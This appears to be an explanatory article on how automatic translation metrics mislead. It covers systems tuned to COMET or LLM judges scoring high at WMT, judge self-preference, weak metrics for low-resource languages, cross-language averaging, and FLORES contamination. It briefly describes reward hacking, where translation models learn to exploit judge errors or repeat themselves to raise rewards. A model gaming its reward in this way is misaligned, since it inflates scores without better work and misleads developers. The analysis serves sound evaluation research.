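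Training data for translation comes largely from the web and contains many bad translations, so developers score the sentence pairs with a reference-free metric and discard the worst. In the WMT25 competition, Kocmi and colleagues computed CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended data and gave them to every team. Fifteen submissions reported elaborate filtering, for example with CometKiwi or an LLM judge. Filtering probably causes only a mild bias, because the model learns from the translations, not the scores.

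Preference training has a more direct effect, because the developer uses a metric to pick the better of two translations of the same source and trains the model to make that one more likely. Direct Quality Optimization, a method from the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, does this with a quality estimation model in place of human preferences. Human evaluation confirmed that the translations had improved, so tuning to a metric can produce a better system as well as a better score.

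In reinforcement learning, the metric typically scores several translations of each source, and training favours those that score above average. *DeepTrans* (2025) describes R1-T1, which used COMET scores as the reward for a reasoning model. DeepTrans itself was trained on a language model's ratings, because good reference translations of literature are hard to collect. Tencent trained Hunyuan-MT with both xCOMET-XXL scores and GEMBA-style ratings from DeepSeek-V3 as rewards. According to the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*, the team also had to penalise repetition, because models tended to repeat themselves late in training. *Mending the Holes* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

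For its next model, Tencent replaced the single overall rating with a rubric. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) lists accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness as the rubric's main criteria. The rubric gives the judge clearer instructions, but the judge is still a language model, so the translation model can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Training on a reward based on one metric can also raise scores on related metrics. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) compares training with one xCOMET-based reward per sentence to training with a reward for each token. Switching to token rewards raised xCOMET from 91.7 to 92.2 and COMET-22, which was not the reward, from 86.1 to 87.2. BLEU rose by 0.8 points, which suggests some real improvement, but chrF fell from 67.6 to 60.1, which is odd because the two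 usually move together.

Reranking leaves the model unchanged. The system writes several candidate translations and outputs the one that a reference-free metric scores highest. Suppose five candidates all deserve 80 points, but the metric's errors are −4, −2, 0, +1 and +5. Reranking picks the last one, and an evaluator who uses the same metric will give it 85. A metric with unrelated errors would give it about 80 on average.

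Kanojia and colleagues found that reranking can substantially lower quality when they used MetricX to select WMT26's pseudo-references. On 2,541 segments, the selected candidate came from an open model such as TranslateGemma, and human raters gave these candidates an average of 65.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also supplied candidates, scored 82.5 with its own competition entry on the same segments. Where the selected candidates came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, they scored only 1.4 points below Gemini's entry. The researchers estimate that always selecting a GPT-5.5 or Gemini candidate would have raised the overall average from about 76 to 81. They also warn that some candidates may come from models tuned on the same kinds of metric used to select them.

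### MBR decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks the candidate that agrees best with the others. It uses a reference-based metric such as COMET, and each candidate *h* is scored with every other candidate *r* as its reference:

expected score of h = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ COMET(source, h, r)

N is the number of candidates. The method treats the candidates as a sample of plausible translations, so the average estimates how well *h* would score against an unknown correct translation. Maximizing the expected score also minimizes the expected loss, or "risk".

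The German sentence *Der Ausschuss hat die Abstimmung auf Dienstag verschoben* means "The committee postponed the vote until Tuesday." The table lists three candidate translations with invented COMET scores.

| Candidate | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The committee moved the vote to Tuesday. | – | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 2. The committee postponed the vote on Tuesday. | 0.84 | – | 0.94 | 0.89 |
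| 3. The committee has postponed the vote on Tuesday. | 0.82 | 0.94 | – | 0.88 |

Only candidate 1 is right, because the other two don't say when the vote will now take place. MBR still picks candidate 2, because candidate 3 is nearly the same sentence with the same mistake. Scoring the result with COMET-22 might not reveal the mistake either, because candidate 2 differs by only one word from the human reference if that reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Tuesday".

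More candidates help if their mistakes differ, but not if the model usually makes the same mistake. For the same reason, Russian translations remained when Kanojia and colleagues applied MBR to their top three candidates for Kazakh. MBR is also unstable when the candidates are close in quality. Only 46% of the documents got the same translation from MBR as from the ranking that had supplied its three candidates. Even so, eleven teams at WMT25 reported using MBR, and nine mentioned using quality estimation separately.

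### Unbabel-Tower70B in 2024

Unbabel, the company behind COMET, entered Tower-70B in all 11 language pairs at WMT24. The organisers' automatic ranking, AutoRank, rescaled the MetricX-23 and CometKiwi scores so that the best of N systems got 1 and the worst got N, then averaged the two. Tower scored 1.0 in every pair.

The human raters placed Tower in the top group of machine systems in 8 language pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9. Tower ranked fifth among the machine systems in English–Spanish, with an average of 88.9 against 93.4 for the leader, Dubformer, and sixth in English–Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues think the likely cause is that Tower used COMET for MBR decoding and AutoRank also included a COMET model.

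This was a fairly mild case. Tower's average human rating was better than Claude's in 5 of the 11 pairs, so people found the two about equally good, while AutoRank put Tower clearly ahead. Tower's combined score of 1.0 means it was first, or almost first, on both metrics, so MetricX, which is not a COMET model, didn't correct the error.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT in 2025

For WMT25 the organisers made AutoRank broader. For most pairs it combined five scores: GEMBA with GPT-4.1 as judge, GEMBA with Cohere's Command A as judge, MetricX-24, xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. MetricX and xCOMET used the reference, and the other three did not. AutoRank first converted each system's score *x* on each metric:

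z = (x − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

Suppose the median xCOMET score is 0.50, the 25th percentile is 0.45 and the best score is 0.65. A system with 0.60 is 0.10 above the median, and dividing that by the 0.20 between the 25th percentile and the best score gives 0.5. Using the 25th percentile instead of the worst score prevents one broken system from squeezing all the others together. AutoRank then averaged the five results with equal weights and rescaled the averages to run from 1 to the number of systems. This puts the metrics on a common scale but doesn't remove a bias they share.

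Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every pair except English–Bhojpuri. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* claims first place in 30 of 31 language pairs, which matches that ranking but not the human one. Human raters covered 16 pairs and put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14 of them. The table compares the two systems in seven pairs. The human translation is ranked alongside the systems, and a range means the statistical tests could not determine the exact rank.

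| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rating (rank) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 (2–4) | 83.8 (6–11) |
| English–Italian | 78.7 (1–4) | 79.4 (1–4) |
| English–Czech | 87.1 (2) | 88.7 (1) |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 (5–6) | 78.8 (2) |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 (5) | 77.6 (2) |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) |

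Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system for its size. It has 7 billion parameters, and in 10 language pairs it was the best open system with at most 20 billion. Its very poor result in Arabic probably has a separate cause, the use of standard Arabic instead of Egyptian.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's reward explains the gap between the two rankings. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives the individual scores for English–Czech, which help to show why combining five metrics didn't prevent the gap. The table shows these scores beside the later human ratings. Laniqo, a participant's system, used both MBR decoding and quality estimation.

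| System | Human | xCOMET-XL | CometKiwi-XL | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | GEMBA, GPT-4.1 | GEMBA, Command A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 0.574 | 0.633 | 6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 | 0.639 | 0.658 | 5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.8 | 0.576 | 0.630 | 6.6 | 89.7 | 84.2 |
| Claude 4 | 79.6 | 0.522 | 0.606 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 78.6 |
| Laniqo | 66.1 | 0.608 | 0.643 | 6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 |

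Four of the five scores were related to parts of Tencent's training recipe, which used xCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA prompt as rewards and CometKiwi as a filter. Shy-hunyuan-MT also had the best score on MetricX, the one exception. The two judges scored it slightly below Gemini, as the human raters did, but the three learned metrics outweighed them.

Laniqo is a clearer example of the same problem. It had the second-best xCOMET score among English–Czech systems, but the judges and the human raters scored it far below the leaders. AutoRank placed it just ahead of Claude 4, which people rated 13.5 points higher. Only one annotator rated English–Czech, but Laniqo also came last among the human-rated systems in eight other language pairs.

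Such errors could also keep better systems out of the human evaluation, since the organisers again used AutoRank to choose the roughly 18 systems for each language pair.

A system that uses metrics heavily can still be excellent. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter model that also used MBR and quality estimation, ranked first with human raters for English–Chinese but only fourth on AutoRank.

### References written by the systems under test

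WMT26's pseudo-references create a similar circularity, even for a system whose developer never used a metric. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the references that Kanojia and colleagues selected. It had the highest chrF of any system against those references, 64.0, but came eighth in the human ratings. A plausible reason is that chrF rewards shared text and some of the references are GPT-5.5's own output. Scoring GPT-5.5 against human translations of the same segments would show how much of its chrF lead depends on the pseudo-references.

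This is compatible with the finding that chrF ranked systems equally well with pseudo-references and human translations (Kendall's tau of 0.83 and 0.82). Moving one system from eighth place to first in a ranking of 30 reverses 7 of the 435 pairs, which lowers tau by only 0.03. The pseudo-references can therefore be good enough for ranking the whole field and still be unfair to the systems that compete with GPT-5.5. Across all 16 language pairs, most of which had no human reference, chrF agreed less with the human ranking (0.63).

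Using human-corrected machine output as reference translations may cause a related bias. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that gave corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. But translations written from scratch came first in Kanojia and colleagues' analysis of the human ratings. The two analyses cover partly different language pairs, so the comparison is rough. FACET may favour text that resembles machine output, or the corrected translations may have been more polished in the pairs it covered.

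### Judges that may favour themselves

An LLM judge may also rate its own translations too highly. Kanojia and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models prefer their own output to equally good output from other models. This bias may affect the TransRubric scores in *Hy-MT3*, because the two judges come from DeepSeek and Qwen, and models from both are among those scored. GEMBA's judge is an OpenAI model. The table gives the results for five models with reasoning on.

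| Model | TransRubric, all tests | GEMBA, all tests | TransRubric, WMT26 | GEMBA, WMT26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 | 92.57 | 83.46 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 | 89.46 | 83.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 | 89.49 | 81.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 | 89.19 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.45 | 82.56 | 91.34 | 83.51 |

Across all the tests, DeepSeek leads by almost 2 points on TransRubric, which it helps to judge, and is fourth on GEMBA, where Claude leads. This is consistent with self-preference but doesn't prove it, because the two scores use different prompts as well as different judges, and the top five models are within 0.7 points of each other on GEMBA. On WMT26, the top two models on TransRubric come from the two companies that supplied its judges, but GEMBA's judge also ranks those two highest.

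DeepSeek also gets no obvious benefit when its reasoning is off, averaging 84.27 on TransRubric, behind Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi and Tencent's two larger models. The table can't separate self-preference from a real difference in quality. That would require each judge's individual scores and human ratings of the same translations.

The English–Czech scores from WMT25 show no simple pattern of self-preference either. As a judge, GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 1.8 points below Gemini's, while Command A, a model from another company, scored GPT-4.1's translations 0.4 points above Gemini's. Human raters put GPT-4.1 almost 8 points below Gemini, so both judges overrated GPT-4.1 relative to Gemini, Command A more so than GPT-4.1 itself.

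### Keeping the score independent

The simplest precaution is to evaluate with a metric that played no part in building the system. For example, Alastruey and colleagues trained Meta's translation model with a reward that was half chrF++ and half MetricX, then used xCOMET to compare the model before and after that training. This is better than reporting the reward, but a learned metric from another developer is only partly independent. Tower and Shy-hunyuan-MT both did very well on MetricX although their developers had tuned them to other metrics. MetricX and the COMET models are trained on many of the same WMT ratings, so they probably share some mistakes.

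A string metric is more independent of a COMET reward, though it has its own biases towards some kinds of system over others. It loses that independence once a developer uses it as a reward. In Meta's early experiments, chrF++ and BLEU rewards improved results on text like the training data, but the improvements generalised poorly when the instructions in that data were too uniform.

Mixing different kinds of metric in the reward should make it harder to exploit. For example, a fluent translation into the wrong language might score well on MetricX but would score very low on chrF++. Mixing metrics in the evaluation is less effective if the evaluator publishes only an average. Kocmi and colleagues divided the systems' scores for each WMT25 paragraph into tenths, separately for each metric. For 24% of the translated paragraphs, the same translation's scores on two metrics were at least six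 tenths apart. Publishing each metric's score separately lets readers notice a case like Laniqo's.

Kanojia and colleagues limited the risk for pseudo-references by selecting them with MetricX instead of a COMET model and by recording which system wrote each one. No system supplied more than a quarter of the references. The records matter most, because they let an evaluator remove GPT-5.5's references and rank the systems again.

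Human ratings are the strongest check, and WMT now relies on them instead of an automatic preselection, but they need checking too. In English–Serbian in 2025, annotators gave translations in the Latin alphabet scores from 10 to 90, although the task required Cyrillic. A researcher then re-rated nine translations of 40 documents and concluded that Claude 4 and one public service had probably scored too high. Gemini still ranked above the human translation after the re-rating.

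A developer can run a check on a similar scale. At 54 seconds per passage, the speed of WMT's contrastive method, one annotator could rate 100 passages from each of two systems in about three hours. Those ratings would be enough to catch a failure like the one in Egyptian Arabic, but usually too few to confirm a lead of one or two points.

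## Low-resource languages and averages over many languages

The annotator in that three-hour check has to read the language well, and such a person is hard to find for many of the languages in FLORES-200. The automatic metrics are also least dependable for these languages. FLORES-200 has 204 language varieties, but COMET-22's encoder, XLM-R, covers only about 100 languages, and people have rated translations into far fewer. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on translation from English into nine languages. Four of them (Indonesian, Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese) have no MQM ratings for training a metric, although Indonesian and Vietnamese have many millions of speakers.

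COMET-22 gives a score without any warning even when XLM-R doesn't cover the language. XLM-R's tokenizer can split almost any text into pieces, down to single characters, but the encoder has learned nothing about what those pieces mean in an uncovered language. The score may then depend on features that have little to do with quality, such as punctuation or words copied from the source.

### Hausa and Fongbe

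*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* compares four language models on 2,500 English sentences. Three people per language also rated 50 sentences from 1 to 5. Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers, is missing from XLM-R's training data. Qwen2.5-7B's Fongbe translations received a COMET score of 0.432 despite a BLEU score of only 0.53 out of 100. The table gives the Fongbe results.

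| Model | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET-22 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 18.63 | 0.356 | 2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 15.60 | 0.365 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.87 | 9.00 | 0.375 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 5.30 | 0.432 | Not rated |

COMET-22 ranked the four models in the opposite order to BLEU and chrF++. Qwen came last on BLEU and chrF++ but third on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. The researchers left Qwen out of the human ratings because its BLEU was so low, so nobody has confirmed that its translations were the worst. The evidence about Gemini is better, because it got 99% of the raters' votes for best system and COMET-22 ranked it last.

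All four COMET scores are also within the range of roughly 0.33 to 0.43 that Zouhar and colleagues found for empty lines and unrelated sentences in other languages, so the differences between the models are probably meaningless.

The string scores also have problems. The Fongbe references came from text collected automatically from the web, and the researchers rated a sample of 50 at 2.94 out of 5. About a third were religious, and some were corrupted or in the wrong language. BLEU and chrF++ still gave their highest scores to the model that the raters preferred. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between these two metrics and the raters, but the rankings printed beside it give 0.5, because the raters, unlike the metrics, put GPT-4o Mini ahead of Claude, by 0.02 points. Neither correlation means much with only three systems and such a small difference.

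XLM-R's training data did include Hausa, and COMET-22 gave more sensible results for that language, scoring Qwen 0.450 and the other three models between 0.584 and 0.597. But COMET-22, BLEU and chrF++ all ranked Claude first, while the raters ranked GPT-4o Mini first, giving it 4.46 to Claude's 4.19.

To explain the Fongbe result, the researchers compared XLM-R's vectors for different texts in the same language. On a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity was 0.996 in Fongbe and 0.995 in Hausa. They conclude that the encoder barely distinguishes between the texts. This can't be the whole explanation, since the two figures are almost equal but COMET-22 did much better in Hausa. They also give no figure for a language such as English, where the similarity might be just as high.

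### Metrics for African languages

Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) made the first COMET model for African languages in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*. They replaced XLM-R with AfroXLM-R, a version adapted to African languages, and trained the metric on WMT's direct-assessment ratings of translations in other languages. To test it, they had native speakers rate translations of FLORES-200 sentences in 13 language pairs. MQM was too complicated for non-professional evaluators, so the raters marked errors in a few simple categories and then gave a score from 0 to 100. AfriCOMET's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.441.

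AfriCOMET was trained on almost no ratings for African languages. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 such ratings, using news sentences and up to six translation systems per language. They trained the SSA-COMET metric on most of these ratings and the WMT ratings, using an encoder that covers 76 languages. The table shows the rank correlation between several metrics and human ratings of single translations. The last row is the average over all ten target languages in the test.

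| Target language | In XLM-R's training data | COMET-22 | chrF++ | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 0.548 | 0.441 | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| Hausa | Yes | 0.405 | 0.402 | 0.502 | 0.471 |
| Kikuyu | No | 0.263 | 0.599 | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| Luo | No | 0.361 | 0.612 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Wolof | No | 0.304 | 0.572 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| Emakhuwa | No | 0.198 | 0.414 | 0.327 | 0.487 |
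| Average of ten | | 0.342 | 0.486 | 0.626 | 0.625 |

XLM-R covers only two of the ten languages, Amharic and Hausa, and these are the only two in which COMET-22 did better than chrF++. In the other eight, COMET-22's correlation averaged 0.31 and chrF++'s averaged 0.50. The best version of AfriCOMET averaged 0.538 over all ten, so it had already achieved most of SSA-COMET's improvement over COMET-22 before the new ratings.

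chrF++ probably looks somewhat too good in this test. When they cleaned the data, Li and colleagues removed translations that people had scored very high and chrF very low, and the reverse. Some of those ratings were no doubt mistakes, but others must have been good paraphrases or fluent mistranslations, which are the cases that string metrics get wrong.

This kind of repair has limits. SSA-COMET did worse than chrF++ on Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that its encoder doesn't cover and its training ratings don't include. Gemini did best, with five rated translations in its prompt as examples. LLM judges did much worse without examples. Asking them to mark errors before giving a score didn't help, and it lowered Gemini's average from 0.625 to 0.590.

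Human ratings are not always consistent enough to use. When two annotators scored the same 300 translations, the correlation between their scores was 0.107 in Zulu and 0.253 in Igbo. Li and colleagues left both languages out of the test. The low agreement in Zulu may be partly because most of the translations were good, since annotators find it harder to agree on how to rank translations when most of the scores are high.

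*AfriScience-MT* (2026), which covers the translation of scientific texts, uses SSA-COMET as its main metric and also reports chrF. A large gap between the two scores can reveal fluent output that isn't a translation of the source.

### Scripts that the encoder handles badly

COMET-22 does well in some languages with far less digital text than German. In the five Indian languages that Salvin and Hingmire studied, its scores agreed better with expert ratings than those of five other metrics, as long as the text was in each language's own script. Its rank correlations with those ratings ranged from 0.42 in Hindi to 0.65 in Malayalam.

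Converting the same texts to Latin letters also hurt COMET-22 the most. Its correlation with human ratings in Tamil fell from 0.63 to 0.24, while the correlations for BLEU, chrF and TER changed by less than 0.07 in every language. Many people type Indian languages in Latin letters, so this is a realistic case for a chatbot. Nobody rated the converted texts, which weakens the experiment. The researchers assumed that the original ratings still applied.

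Their correction for comparing scripts, COMET-QN, can't restore the lost correlation, because it leaves the order of the translations within each language unchanged.

To correct the ranking, they trained a second model to predict the score in the original script from the score in Latin letters, the number of tokens in the text, and how much information each token carries. They trained it on four languages and tested it on the fifth. On average it recovered 17.1% of the lost correlation. The best result was in Gujarati (38.6%), but in Marathi it made the ranking worse.

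Marathi was also the only language whose average score rose after conversion to Latin script, mainly because bad translations scored higher. One translation that experts had rated 0 out of 25 went from 36.6 to 62.7. The researchers think Latin spelling removes distinctions that Marathi marks with small signs, so a wrong word looks more like the right one.

Other researchers have retrained the metric instead. *IndicMT Eval* (2022), the source of the expert ratings in this experiment, also introduced Indic-COMET, whose scores matched human ratings for Indian languages more closely than the original COMET's did. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) presents another metric trained on Indian-language ratings. *Which Metric for Which Script?*, listed in the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, compares automatic metrics and LLM judges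 for low-resource Indian languages.

### Where chrF and spBLEU fail

In 2025, WMT's organisers took a simpler approach and ranked systems for Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, by chrF++ alone. This was sensible because XLM-R covers neither language. But chrF was still a poor metric for Bhojpuri, only slightly better than COMET-22 at finding translations that people had rated as failures. Robinson and colleagues had used string metrics on FLORES-200 for a similar reason.

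Spelling is often unsettled in low-resource languages, which lowers the scores of correct translations on string metrics. Yoruba has a standard spelling, but people often leave out the accents in everyday writing. An accent can change a word's meaning, as in *ọkọ* ("husband") and *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle"), but chrF lowers the score by about the same amount for a missing accent whether or not the meaning changes. Computers can also store an accented letter in more than one way, so a program can treat identical words as different unless it first converts both texts to the same form.

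Dialects cause a similar problem. A reference is written in one variety, so a good translation into a neighbouring variety can lose points in every sentence. When the translation and the reference use different scripts, the translation loses almost all its points, as ChatGPT's did in Serbian. Manipuri has the same problem because it is written in both the Bengali script and its own script, Meetei Mayek.

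String metrics can also score output too high when it is in a closely related language, for example when a model asked for Magahi writes Hindi. *Evaluating Extremely Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) studies this in Magahi, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. It recommends looking at BLEU and chrF++ together, because a large difference between them can indicate copied source text, invented content or spelling errors. Learned metrics may be no more reliable, since they can treat Magahi as Hindi and score it too high.

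spBLEU has the further problem that its tokenizer doesn't cover many of these languages. It may still rank two systems correctly there, but its scores can't be compared with those in French.

In *bytF*, Dabre, Hour and Song propose comparing bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. A character in most Indian scripts takes three bytes, so two different vowel signs can still match in part. In tests on five Indian languages, Chinese and Japanese, the metric did about as well as chrF or better. It doesn't solve the problems of dialect or a second script.

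### The same mistakes, different scores

Developers who test a model in fifty languages usually average the scores. This assumes that a point means the same in every language. Salvin and Hingmire give a counterexample, the sentence "Hydrogen ions are protons that had their electrons stripped off them." Experts found no errors in either the Malayalam or the Hindi translation, but COMET-22 scored the Malayalam one 95.6 and the Hindi one 33.0, close to the score it gives an empty line.

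Liu and colleagues tested this systematically. They took 102 FLORES sentences, had GPT-4o insert serious errors into the reference translations, and asked native speakers to reject any insertion that hadn't worked. They then combined these errors to make translations with one to five serious errors each, in all nine languages. The table gives average scores for four of the languages.

| Target language | COMET-22, 1 error | COMET-22, 3 errors | COMET-22, 5 errors | chrF++, 1 error | chrF++, 3 errors | chrF++, 5 errors |
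|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 90.4 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 54.3 | 41.7 |
| French | 86.5 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 90.4 | 75.7 | 65.3 |
| Lao | 88.2 | 79.1 | 71.2 | 87.3 | 69.9 | 57.4 |
| Sinhala | 92.5 | 85.9 | 79.6 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 66.7 |

COMET-22 and chrF++ favour different languages. A Sinhala translation with three serious errors scores almost as high on COMET-22 as a French one with one, while a Chinese translation with one error scores lower on chrF++ than a French one with three. Chinese scores above French on COMET-22 but far below it on chrF++.

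The scores also fall at different rates. Going from one error to five lowers the COMET score by 22 points in French but only 13 in Sinhala, so a model's average drops less if it is bad at Sinhala than if it is equally bad at French. xCOMET, MetricX and two kinds of LLM-based metric also gave different scores across languages to translations with the same number of errors. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because every translation is a copy of the reference with errors inserted, and an inserted error may do more harm in one language than in another. But the gaps are so large that this probably doesn't explain all of them.

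### Two systems and three languages

The next table is an invented example. It shows how averaging can produce opposite winners even when two metrics agree about every language.

| System and metric | French | Swahili | Luo | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, chrF | 68 | 58 | 40 | 55.3 |
| System B, chrF | 70 | 60 | 28 | 52.7 |
| System A, COMET-22 | 86 | 81 | 56 | 74.3 |
| System B, COMET-22 | 88 | 83 | 55 | 75.3 |

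On both metrics, B scores higher in French and Swahili and A scores higher in Luo. But A has the higher mean chrF, while B has the higher mean COMET-22. On chrF, A's 12-point lead in Luo outweighs B's two small leads. COMET-22 is barely sensitive to the quality of Luo text, so A's lead there is only one point, and B's leads in the other two languages outweigh it. A developer could truthfully report either system as better "on average over three languages".

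There are several other ways to combine the results.

| Method | Result on chrF | Result on COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | A ahead by 2.7 | B ahead by 1.0 |
| Languages won | B, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | B 1.33, A 1.67 | B 1.33, A 1.67 |
| Languages won by a clear margin | A, 1 to 0 | B, 2 to 0 |

Counting wins removes the conflict because it uses only the order of the systems within each language. It also allows a different metric for each language, such as SSA-COMET for Luo and COMET-22 for French, whose scores it would make no sense to average. But every win counts the same, even though the 12 chrF points in Luo might separate a usable translation from a useless one, while people might not notice the 2 points in French.

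The last row is an attempt to fix this by counting only leads above the 2025 thresholds for a significant difference in human ratings (2.8 points for chrF and 1.7 for COMET-22), but the conflict returns. Those thresholds are averages over WMT's language pairs, and nobody has established thresholds for Luo.

Another weakness of average ranks is that they depend on the other systems in the comparison. Suppose a third system is worse than both A and B in French and Swahili but falls between them in Luo. B drops to third place in Luo, and A and B tie at an average rank of 1.67. Adding a fourth system like the third would put A ahead, although neither A's translations nor B's have changed.

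Liu and colleagues still average over languages, but first put the scores on a common scale. For each language, they subtract the mean score of their test translations and divide by the standard deviation. Because they know how many errors those translations contain, this scaling shouldn't hide a real difference in quality between languages, as COMET-QN can. The gain was small. With all nine languages, Kendall's tau between COMET-22 and the true order of artificial systems rose from 0.89 to 0.93 for whole systems, and from 0.42 to 0.48 for single translations.

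Rescaling can do harm when the metric hardly works for a language. COMET-22's scores for Fongbe covered a range of only 0.076, and dividing them by their small standard deviation would make those meaningless differences count as much as real ones in French. The evaluator has to leave such a language out or score it with another metric.

The choice of languages affects all of these methods. FLORES-200 includes several varieties of Arabic, so a system that is good at Arabic can win several times for much the same skill. In a simple average, a language with two million speakers counts as much as one with 500 million. That weighting may suit a project on low-resource languages but not a company that wants to know how well a model will serve its customers.

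Reporting the scores for each language lets readers weight the languages themselves, and a count of the languages each system wins, given beside the mean, shows whether a few languages are responsible for the result. Robinson and colleagues gave both when they compared NLLB with ChatGPT, and NLLB was well ahead by mean score and by win count.

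## What happens when public test sets are reused for years

In 2023, Robinson and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's models had seen the original English sentences of FLORES. Evaluators still use those sentences, and the translations have also been on the web for years. A model that saw a test item during training may recall the reference instead of translating the source, a problem researchers call contamination. Native speakers have also had time to find mistakes in the references, and the best models now score close to full marks.

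### How test sentences reach training data

The English sentences in FLORES were online before the test set was made, on Wikimedia sites of a kind that public text collections routinely include. The translations became public when FLORES was released, and web crawlers can pick up any copies people post elsewhere. Researchers also build new datasets from FLORES. The reading comprehension test Belebele takes its passages from it, so developers who train on Belebele also train on FLORES text, perhaps without knowing it.

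Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, searched a mix of public training corpora for test sentences before starting their experiments. They flagged an example if a single match covered more than 70% of its source or its reference. They flagged 681 of 10,172 examples from WMT 2023 (about 7%) and 900 of 3,036 from FLORES (almost 30%). The FLORES examples were translations into English from Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, so each English reference appeared three times. The 900 could be 300 English sentences from Wikimedia articles, each counted once per language, but this is a guess.

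In most tests a leaked question comes with its answer, but the source and reference in a translation test are both ordinary texts, and either can appear in training data without the other. Kocyigit and colleagues therefore leaked test data in several ways. The table adds an example of how each kind of leak could happen with FLORES.

| What leaks | How it could happen with FLORES | Effect on BLEU in the experiment |
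|---|---|---|
| Source only | The English article, for translation out of English | Small and inconsistent |
| Reference only | The English article, for translation into English | Small and inconsistent |
| Both, as separate texts | Two downloaded files, one per language | Larger than with the reference alone |
| Both, as a labelled pair | A training dataset containing translation exercises | Up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger |

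The models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and each trained on 325 billion tokens. The researchers removed the flagged examples from their test sets. They then resumed training from copies of each model saved partway through, with WMT 2023 test examples swapped into the remaining data. Each example appeared 1, 10 or 100 times.

Test pairs are also good training material, so part of the gain could have come from better translation. To check, the researchers scored the same models on WMT 2024 texts, which had not leaked. With labelled pairs, the average gain was up to 26 BLEU points larger on the leaked texts than on the new ones, so most of the gain on the leaked texts came from memorization.

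Models also forget some of the leaked test data as training continues. In one German–English run with 100 copies of the test data, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Copies spread evenly through training had the most lasting effect, and this is probably how most leaks happen, since developers shuffle their data.

Even 100 copies of each pair raised BLEU by less than one point in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. A model apparently needs some grasp of a language before it can memorise translations from it. The researchers ran each condition only once. Models today are far larger than 8 billion parameters, and if the effect keeps growing with size, it could exceed 30 points.

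### Recall from a different source language

BLOOMZ is a real case of paired contamination, because its developers trained it on FLORES-200. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its BLEU scores on FLORES with its scores on two other collections of Indian-language translations.

| Test set | English–Malayalam | English–Odia | English–Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 75.4 | 69.2 | 87.6 |
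| PMIndia | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mann-ki-Baat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

BLOOMZ can't translate into these languages at all, but on FLORES it looks better than any system that hasn't trained on the test set. It also scored above 10 BLEU into a few languages from Ewe and Maori, neither of which it had trained on. FLORES has the same sentences in every language, so a model that learned a reference translation from one source language can reproduce it when given another.

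A model can reproduce a memorized translation even when the source text has been reworded. Tan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate the Portuguese sentences into Vietnamese, then had BLOOMZ translate the result into Tamil. BLOOMZ scored 79 BLEU, although the new Vietnamese text shared little wording with the FLORES version. Names and numbers usually survive such rewording, so they may trigger the recall.

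This seems to conflict with Kocyigit and colleagues' finding that a leaked reference alone does little harm. The results probably differ because BLOOMZ learned its references as answers to translation requests, while the references in the controlled study were standalone text, not linked to a source.

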